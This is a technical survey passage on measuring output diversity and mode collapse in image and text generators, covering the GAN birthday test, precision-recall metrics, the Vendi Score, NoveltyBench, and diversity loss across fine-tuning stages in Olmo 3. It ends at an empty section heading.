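In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half, although there are 365 days to choose from. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this fact into a test for image generators:

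1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Let software pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches, to find the batch size at which duplicates turn up half the time.

If a generator has N equally likely images, the probability of at least one duplicate in a batch of s images is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). Setting this to one half gives N = s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 s². Arora and Zhang use the rougher rule N ≈ s².

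They tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard GAN, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. By their rule, this means the GAN could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, or about 115,000 by the fuller formula. A generator that returned training photographs at random would need a batch of about 527 for an even chance of a duplicate. The closest training photographs showed visibly different faces, so the GAN was not copying them. A second type of GAN needed batches of 1,000, which implies between 700,000 and a million distinct faces.

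These figures assume that all images are equally likely. If one image has a probability of 10% and the rest are spread over billions, a batch of 20 will contain a duplicate about 61% of the time. The test therefore bounds only the effective number of images, and the generator may be able to produce many more, each very rarely. Arora and Zhang accept this because they regard such an uneven distribution as a failure too.

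The birthday test can find collapse within classes that the Inception Score misses. Arora and Zhang also tested a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They considered it the best available for that dataset, partly because of its Inception Score. Finding duplicates took batches of 500 pictures for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. The car result corresponds to an effective number of about 1,800 distinct pictures, fewer than the 6,000 car pictures in the dataset.

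The test needs sharp images. An older kind of generator produced faces so blurred that people could not tell whether two pictures showed the same face.

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single distance with two numbers. Precision describes how much of the generator's output belongs to the target distribution, and recall how much of the target the generator covers. Formally, a generator Q has precision α at recall β with respect to a target P if the two share a component μ such that

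P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

where ν_P is the part of the target that the generator misses and ν_Q is the part of its output that does not belong. If the target is half dogs and half cats and the generator produces only dogs, μ is the dogs, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

When the generator's distribution only partly matches the target, the mismatch can be counted as low precision, low recall or some of both. Suppose the target is half dogs and half cats, but the generator produces 90% dogs and 10% cats. If all of its output is counted as correct, precision is 100% but recall is only 56%. If it is instead counted as covering the whole target, recall is 100% but precision is only 20%, because the other 80% of its output is surplus dogs. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore report a curve of all such pairs. Where precision equals recall on this curve, both are 0.6, which is one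 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

One method computes a precision-recall curve for images by sorting generated and real pictures into 20 clusters by their features and comparing the cluster sizes. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) found in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* that this method gives misleading results for collapsed generators. Many near-identical pictures can form a cluster that contains no real pictures, and the method then reports low precision even though the images are of high quality.

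Kynkäänniemi and colleagues draw a ball around each real and generated picture in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour from the same set. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one real picture's ball. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one generated picture's ball. They use k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures.

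As an example with one feature and k = 1, suppose the real pictures lie in two groups, at 0, 1, 2 and at 10, 11, 12, so every real ball has a radius of 1. A collapsed generator produces pictures only in the first group, at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1. All six lie inside real balls, so precision is 1. The generated balls have a radius of 0.4 and contain only the first three real pictures, so recall is 0.5, which correctly reflects that the generator misses half of the real pictures.

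If the generator produces a garbled picture at 20 instead of the one at 2.1, the garbled picture's nearest generated neighbour is at 1.7. Its ball therefore has a radius of 18.3 and contains the whole second group. Recall rises to 1, although the generator still produces nothing like the second group.

Two later measures, density and coverage, reduce this sensitivity to outliers. Naeem and colleagues proposed them in 2020, and *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) lists their paper among several successors to Sajjadi and colleagues' work. Both measures use balls drawn only around real pictures. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated picture. Density is the average number of these balls that each generated picture falls in, divided by k, and can exceed 1.

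| Measure | Collapsed generator | Same, with one garbled picture |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Density | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Coverage stays at 0.5 because a generated picture cannot enlarge a real picture's ball. Outliers among the real pictures can still distort the scores. If the real picture at 12 were at 30 instead, its ball would stretch from 11 to 49 and the garbled picture would count as realistic, raising precision back to 1. Density would be less affected, because the garbled picture would lie in only one real ball, while the other generated pictures would lie in two each. Coverage would also rise, to 0.67, but one oversized ball can add at most one real picture's share.

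Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied precision and recall to StyleGAN, a generator of faces. Users of such generators often "truncate" them, restricting the random inputs to a narrower range, which gives better pictures but less variety. With maximal truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell. They also found two versions of StyleGAN with almost equal FIDs, though one made good but rather similar faces and the other made faces that were nearly all visibly broken. For BigGAN, which generates all of ImageNet's classes, the FID was good for lemons and broccoli although recall was very low. Pictures of lemons vary little, so a generator can miss most of that variation and still get a good FID.

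FID, precision, recall and coverage cannot expose memorisation when the training pictures are the target.

### Diffusion models and preference training

Newer image generators mostly work from a text prompt, so a test can measure either how much the pictures vary for a single prompt or whether they change as they should when the prompt changes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the second in FLUX.1 Dev, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, or lighting and tone.

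The experiment compared the original model with versions fine-tuned to score higher on a reward model of human preferences. In the table, lower scores mean more variety in the faces column, and higher scores mean more variety in the other three.

| Version | Reward score | Faces | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
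| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the reward most also lost the most variety, which Chen and colleagues call "preference mode collapse". The Flow-GRPO version drew near-identical faces for prompts that described different people. SRPO lost variety only in tone, but its reward score fell below the original model's. Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align, corrects for the reward model's biases and improved on the original model on every measure, so the loss is avoidable. The choice of reward also matters. When they added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style score was 0.133 instead of 0.044.

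Part of the decline may reflect poorer prompt-following in general rather than mode collapse. On GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, the Flow-GRPO version's score fell from 0.663 to 0.517. A model that follows prompts less well will also score lower on a benchmark that relies on prompts to elicit variety.

### Token-based models and their codebooks

Some image generators produce pictures the way language models produce text, one token or group of tokens at a time. A separate network, the tokeniser, first turns pictures into tokens. Its encoder converts each patch of a picture into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A decoder turns the chosen entries back into a picture. The generator can use only the entries in the codebook, so a poor codebook limits the variety of its pictures even before it is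 trained.

*Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Developers commonly fill the codebook at the start with outputs of an untrained encoder, which gives similar descriptions to very different pictures, so the entries begin close together and tend to stay that way. The remedy is to train the encoder without a codebook first and fill the codebook afterwards.

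The tests used small versions of two generators, MaskGIT and VAR, on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. Perplexity here is the effective number of codebook entries in use, out of 16,384. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, averaged here over pairs of generated pictures.

| | MaskGIT, usual | MaskGIT, remedy | VAR, usual | VAR, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the codebook | 925 | 5,312 | 2,802 | 7,045 |
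| LPIPS between pictures | 0.668 | 0.677 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| FID of generated pictures | 14.75 | 14.60 | 12.88 | 10.44 |

The codebooks changed far more than the pictures did. MaskGIT's effective number of entries rose almost sixfold, but the average difference between its pictures rose by only about 1%, and VAR's rose by about 5%. The average difference between pairs has no target value, and noise could also raise it, though the lower FIDs make that unlikely here. It can also miss collapse, because a generator that produces only two very different pictures has a fairly high average. The Vendi Score, an effective number based on similarities, would be close to 2 for that generator.

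Zhao and colleagues distinguish a shrunken codebook from one with "dead" entries that are never used. An existing fix for dead entries raised the perplexity of VAR's codebook to 6,920 but barely improved the tokeniser's reconstructions, which suggests that unused entries were not the main problem. Their other indicator of shrinkage, the average distance between codebook entries, is harder to interpret. Their remedy raised it from 1.19 to 7.56, but combining that remedy with the existing fix gave the best reconstructions even though the distance was only 0.93.

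On a dataset of about 6,700 medical photographs of eyes, the remedy again made VAR's pictures slightly more varied. MaskGIT's codebook had shrunk there too, but its pictures were not noticeably less diverse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small and too uniform for the effect to show.

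## Measuring the diversity of generated text

To measure the diversity of text, as with images, researchers take a set of samples and judge how different they are. Two answers can share most of their words but mean different things, or share almost none and mean the same thing.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and across models

A claim that generated text lacks diversity can mean that a model's answers to one prompt are too alike, that its answers to different prompts are too alike, or that different models give the same answers. A model that has a different joke for each topic, but always tells the same one for a given topic, has no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. If ten models each always name the same tree, and no two models name the same one, the effective number of answers is 1 for each model and 10 for their pooled answers. The pooled number is also 10 if every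 model chooses evenly among the same ten trees, so a pooled score can't be used to determine whether each model varies its answers.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) compares stories across different prompts, whereas most studies draw many answers to the same prompt. It uses 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts described authors who differed in education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newest of the three models, repeatedly produced the same plots and characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary, whichever author the prompt described.

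### Measures of wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. Here are two pairs of metaphors:

- "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief"
- "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like a stream"

The pair with the thief has 8 words, 5 of them distinct, so its distinct-1 is 0.63. The pair with the stream has 10 words, 9 of them distinct, so it scores 0.90, although both of its sentences make the same comparison.

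Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because words start to recur. Someone who draws words evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000 will use about 95 different words in 100 draws but only 632 in 1,000 draws, so distinct-1 falls from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the source is the same. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number that even draws would produce. For C n-grams from a vocabulary of V:

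EAD = different n-grams / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

Both samples now score 1. Real words are far from equally common, so the correction removes only part of the effect of length.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. The references are the model's other answers, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. The text compression ratio is the size of a file containing all the answers divided by the file's compressed size, so repetitive text gets a high ratio. Longer answers and shared formatting also raise the ratio, and gzip, a common compression program, misses repeats more than about 32,000 characters apart. Both measures compare wording, so they miss answers that express the same idea in different words, such as the river and the stream.

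### Measures of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as vectors and is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. It is easy to compute, but like any average it can hide the shape of the distribution. A set in which one answer dominates and a few are very different can score the same as a set in which all the answers differ slightly from each other.

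An inference classifier labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) use such a classifier to score logical diversity. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. But many real differences involve no contradiction, such as the difference between "Terence Tao won the Fields Medal" and "Maryam Mirzakhani won the Fields Medal", which are both true. When a model contradicts itself on contested moral questions, Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether it represents several viewpoints or is incoherent.

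A researcher can also sort answers into groups with the same meaning and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) puts two answers in the same group unless a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label what each metaphor compares its subject to. The number of groups depends on how finely the researcher divides the answers, and a plain count ignores the groups' sizes and how much they differ from one another.

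*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of diversity using an older scheme from outside computer science. Variety is the number of groups, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how much the groups differ. An effective number of groups reflects variety and balance but not disparity.

### The Vendi Score

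The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) is an effective number that accounts for all three aspects without sorting the outputs into groups. It needs only a sample of n outputs and a function that scores each pair's similarity, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for unrelated ones. These similarities form an n × n matrix, K.

For two identical outputs and one unrelated output, the matrix, divided by n = 3, is

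| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0) gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), which is 2/3 of the original list. Multiplying it by (0, 0, 1) gives 1/3 of that list, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives all zeros, so the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

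The non-zero eigenvalues are exactly the shares of the two groups. This holds whenever outputs fall into groups that are identical inside and unrelated to each other: a group of m outputs contributes one eigenvalue of m/n, and the rest are zero. For similarities between 0 and 1 there are no clean groups, but the eigenvalues still cannot be negative and still add up to one (provided the similarity function meets a technical condition, which cosine similarity does). They can therefore stand in for shares. The Vendi Score is e raised to their entropy, in nats:

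VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Here the entropy is (2/3) × 0.405 + (1/3) × 1.099 = 0.637, and the score is e^0.637, or 1.89. The score is a little below 2 because one of the two distinct outputs appears twice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores. The order-2 score is 1 / Σλ², which here equals the inverse of the collision probability, 1.8.

The Vendi Score also depends on how features combine. For example, four stories might vary in setting (desert or sea) and ending (happy or sad), with the similarity of two stories defined as the share of those features they have in common. If both desert stories end happily and both sea stories end sadly, the score is 2. If the four stories cover all four combinations, the score is 2.83. The average similarity is the same in both cases, so the mean distance does not distinguish them.

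A Vendi Score has no built-in target. Random strings score very highly, and Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting the score alongside a measure of quality. Any fault in the similarity function also affects the score.

### Testing the measures

A diversity measure should itself be tested on text whose relative diversity is already known. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) introduces two such tests. In the decoding test, a language model wrote sets of answers at different temperatures, and a good measure should give higher scores to sets written at higher temperatures. In the content test, paid workers wrote sets of answers with either high or low variety of content, but varied the wording in both. In one low-variety set, five differently worded answers to a question about what someone had missed all meant "not much". The tasks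 were ending a short story, replying to an online comment and completing a three-word prompt.

Measures based on n-grams did well on the decoding test and poorly on the content test. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its content. Measures based on embeddings did better on content, but human raters did much better still. In the pilot studies, though, raters gave badly written sets lower diversity scores and struggled to judge more than ten answers at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the automatic measures based on neural networks did worse on a subset where wording gave no clue to the diversity of content, so part of their apparent sensitivity to content had come from wording.

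Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures in 2026. They built series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, and increased only one of variety, balance or disparity within each series. They then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Some series used artificial points and others used sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the average rank correlation on the Wikipedia sentences for the best measure in each of the study's four families of measures, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

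| Measure | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | A network built over the embeddings | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Distances from each item to the centre of its cluster | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | Distance from each item to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | Eigenvalues of the similarity matrix | 0.77 |

The mean embedding distance, the most popular measure, did reasonably well on artificial points, but its correlation roughly halved on real sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using it. For general use, they recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi Score. No measure responded to only one of the three aspects. About 18% of the sentences they checked had little to do with their assigned topic, which may have lowered all the correlations. The test also used large collections of sentences, and the ranking may differ for ten or fifty answers to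 a single prompt.

### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of its 1,100 prompts and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Their own prompts ask for random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing and opinions.

For each prompt, a model gives ten answers at temperature 1, each in a separate conversation. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small classifier on them to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A program takes the ten answers in order, compares each with a random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The final number of groups is the number of distinct answers. On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels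 79% of the time (an appendix gives 71%), so the count for any single prompt is rough.

The benchmark's utility score combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, but an answer equivalent to an earlier one counts as zero:

utility = [0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰)] × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × (quality of answer i if new, otherwise 0)

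A model that gives ten different answers of quality 10 scores 10, while one that repeats a single such answer ten times scores 2.24. A second, different answer of quality 10 adds 1.79 if it comes second but only 0.30 if it comes tenth.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
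| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 | 1.76 |

Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers, most clearly in the Gemma family. But Llama 3.1 405B gave more than the 70B model, and GPT-4o gave more than GPT-4o mini. The Llama models come from three different releases, and developers may fine-tune small and large models differently, so size may not be the cause.

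Eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 hand-written prompts to provide a human comparison. Their answers were more varied than eight samples from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. When asked to name a Fields Medal winner, the eight people gave seven different names, while the five printed answers from GPT-4o included only two. When asked for the best car of 2023, the people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. All eight people worked or studied at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues expect answers from a less uniform group to vary even more.

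This comparison uses a group of people's answers as the target distribution. One person asked the car question eight times would probably give the same answer each time, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a model should resemble the group or the individual. The models produced more variety than under repeated sampling when each new request included the earlier answers and asked for a different one, and all three then roughly matched the human writers. Rewording the prompt or adding a general instruction to be original helped only slightly.

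### Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers are, within and between models. They filtered 37,426 real requests to GPT-4 to build Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 requests with no single right answer. Over half ask for creative content, and others ask for ideas, explanations or speculation. For the main experiment, they took 100 of these prompts and drew 50 answers per prompt from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and gave details for 25.

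Within a single model, the average similarity of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family returned the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of all 25 models, the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average.

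For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different prompts usually have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this comparison exaggerates the results, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a format. They took answers from 43 of the original models and measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. They identified these pairs once with a language model's labels and once by clustering the embeddings.

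| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61% |

(The last row comes from a run with min-p sampling, a decoding method meant to increase variety.)

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore normal for two different ideas about the same thing. All pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after this correction. The figure of eight models is similarly hard to interpret. It would be 1 if every model wrote in its own distinct way and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 varied writers.

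Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For metaphors about twelve topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier result, so the newer models show no obvious improvement. On time, one of the least varied topics, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a comparison to a river. The effective number of comparisons for time was 6.23, partly because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

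Neither study has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why temperature is a poor remedy

Raising the temperature always increases the entropy of each token's distribution, but may not restore the missing modes. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse the effect of temperature using precision and recall, where recall is the coverage of the target distribution. Recall based only on which outputs are possible would not change with temperature, so they use the precision-recall curve of Sajjadi and colleagues, which accounts for probabilities.

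The argument is that few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text, and that a small probability spread over a huge number of wrong tokens grows quickly as the temperature rises. In a simplified case, a text can open in two equally good ways, but the model gives one of them a probability of only 10%. At the next token, 20 acceptable continuations share 99% of the probability, and 50,000 unacceptable ones share the remaining 1%.

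| Temperature | Rare opening | Acceptable next token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.128 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.041 |

As temperature rises, coverage of the rare opening improves a little and then falls sharply. Errors accumulate in longer texts. If ten such tokens follow the opening, the probability of an acceptable text with the rare opening falls from 0.090 at temperature 1 to 0.064 at 1.2. Top-p and top-k sampling can remove many of the wrong tokens, but they may also remove rare good ones.

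Verine and colleagues conclude that it is better to train a model for high recall and then lower the temperature if its answers are too erratic. Training objectives designed to improve recall did so in most of their experiments.

### Other sources of misleading scores

Diversity scores can count mistakes and low-quality answers as variety. In NoveltyBench, Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but its utility was below GPT-4o's, which means that much of its variety was of little use. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity twice, over all answers and over the correct ones. The difference shows how much of the variety came from mistakes. A model trained on a diversity score can also learn to exploit the score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a small model to give more varied answers, rewards diversity only in answers above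 a quality threshold and penalises excessive length and switching languages. After training, 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" contained 40 different shades, up from 18.

*Sample size.* A count of distinct answers cannot exceed the number of answers drawn. The Vendi Score also grows with the sample. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 2.4 for 10 answers, 3.5 for 50 and 6.6 for 1,000. The small differences between answers add up, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

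*Length and style.* Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompts, which changed the median answer length to between 0.74 and 3 times the original. Telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés raised the effective rank of the embeddings, a close relative of the Vendi Score, from 17.4 to 28.9 within models. Length cannot explain this increase, since this wording produced the shortest answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, so more varied phrasing may account for much of the increase in effective rank. Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can also move in opposite directions, as they do during fine-tuning of the Olmo 3 models.

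Mean embedding distance depends on the embedding model used. Su and colleagues found that it tracked both variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. With a third, it tracked balance well but variety poorly. An embedding model for writing style could not detect differences in topic at all. A threshold such as 0.8 therefore means different things with different embedding models.

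### A measurement procedure

The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies.

1. State the target distribution and what counts as a different answer. For a claim about lost creativity, the target might be one answer each from many people, and a difference might mean a different central idea.
2. Choose many prompts that allow several good answers, before looking at any results. Add a few with a known distribution, such as dice rolls, as a check.
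3. Draw the same number of answers to each prompt from every model, each in a new conversation. Use temperature 1 without top-k or top-p sampling where possible, and record the settings. Collect equally many answers from the target, and check that human answers really come from humans.
4. Check the quality of every answer. Calculate each score once for all answers and once for the acceptable ones, and draw equal numbers of acceptable answers before comparing models.
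5. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Have people label at least 100 pairs and report how often the automatic grouping agrees with them. Give the share of the largest group as well as the effective number of groups.
6. Calculate the Vendi Score or Graph Entropy with a named embedding model, then repeat with another. To learn what a given similarity means, measure it for pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.
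7. Compare the lengths of the answers and add a measure of wording such as EAD. If lengths differ a lot, repeat the analysis on answers of similar length.
8. For a claim about several models, compare the variety within each model with that of the pool. For a claim about sameness across prompts, compare answers to different prompts with the target's answers to those same prompts.
9. Report the gap from the target for each prompt as well as the average. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because 50 answers to one prompt reveal little about how a model handles others.

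## How much diversity fine-tuning removes, and at which stage

Most studies of fine-tuning take the base model as the target distribution and measure how much of its diversity remains after each stage. Their findings differ on which stage removes the most diversity.

### An early misattribution

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, Conjecture, 2022) compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that the question has no single answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. For text-davinci-002, the most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference,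 and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the model gave a different answer.

janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated answers, a form of SFT. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Both posts compared finished models whose training was largely secret, so neither could isolate the effect of one stage.

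In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) ran controlled tests, mainly on small models from the open Pythia family. They measured both how widely a model spreads its probability at each token and how much its finished answers differ. SFT and reward-based training affected these two kinds of diversity differently, so the stage that appears responsible can depend on the measure. It may also depend on the task. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the loss of diversity to DPO in stories, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning.

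### Diversity by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters:

- The base model.
- Three stages of the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- Three stages of the Instruct line, which answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models, and again DPO and RLVR followed.
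- Six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RLVR, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or general tasks.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, maths, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before comparing the answers, mainly by the mean distance between their embeddings. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

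| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1. Switching from their recommended settings to the study's lowered the base model's score by only 11%, so the difference in settings does not explain the losses.

Instruct's SFT restored some diversity, even though the figure for the Instruct line is −38%, because it started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. On one-sentence news summaries, for example, the mean embedding distance was 0.45 for the base model, 0.09 after Think's SFT and 0.28 after Instruct's. DPO then cut it to 0.08. The Think line had much less diversity left for DPO to remove.

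Some results differ from the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the Instruct line's distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and RLVR then lowered it to 0.078.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the two lines' different paths to their data, especially Think's reliance on two teacher models. The comparison cannot establish this, because the lines also differ in their starting point, kinds of task, DPO pairs and whether the examples include reasoning. Retraining a collapsed model on almost any new examples might restore some diversity.

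Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the data matter in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories. The sets were alike in size and source but covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with a narrower range of topics. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also found that synthetic data from diverse sources can help a fine-tuned model keep its breadth.

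RL-Zero's 93% does not show that RLVR is harmless to diversity, because the training improved these models much less. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. In the other two lines, RLVR started from models that had already lost most of their diversity.

#### Wording and meaning

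Fine-tuning reduced variety in content more than variety in wording. On story prompts, the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, while EAD, which measures variety of wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Between the same two models, EAD rose on ten tasks and fell on five: one-sentence summaries, GSM8K, algebra and two programming tasks. Part of the rise on stories may come from less repetition within each story, because EAD pools the words of all 16 answers.

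The Vendi Score for stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but it uses the same embeddings as the mean distance, so it is not independent confirmation. A language model judge still preferred the final Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

On PRISM, a set of contested questions, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Its logical diversity score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, so its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. The final Instruct model scored 0.95.

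#### Suppressing the reasoning

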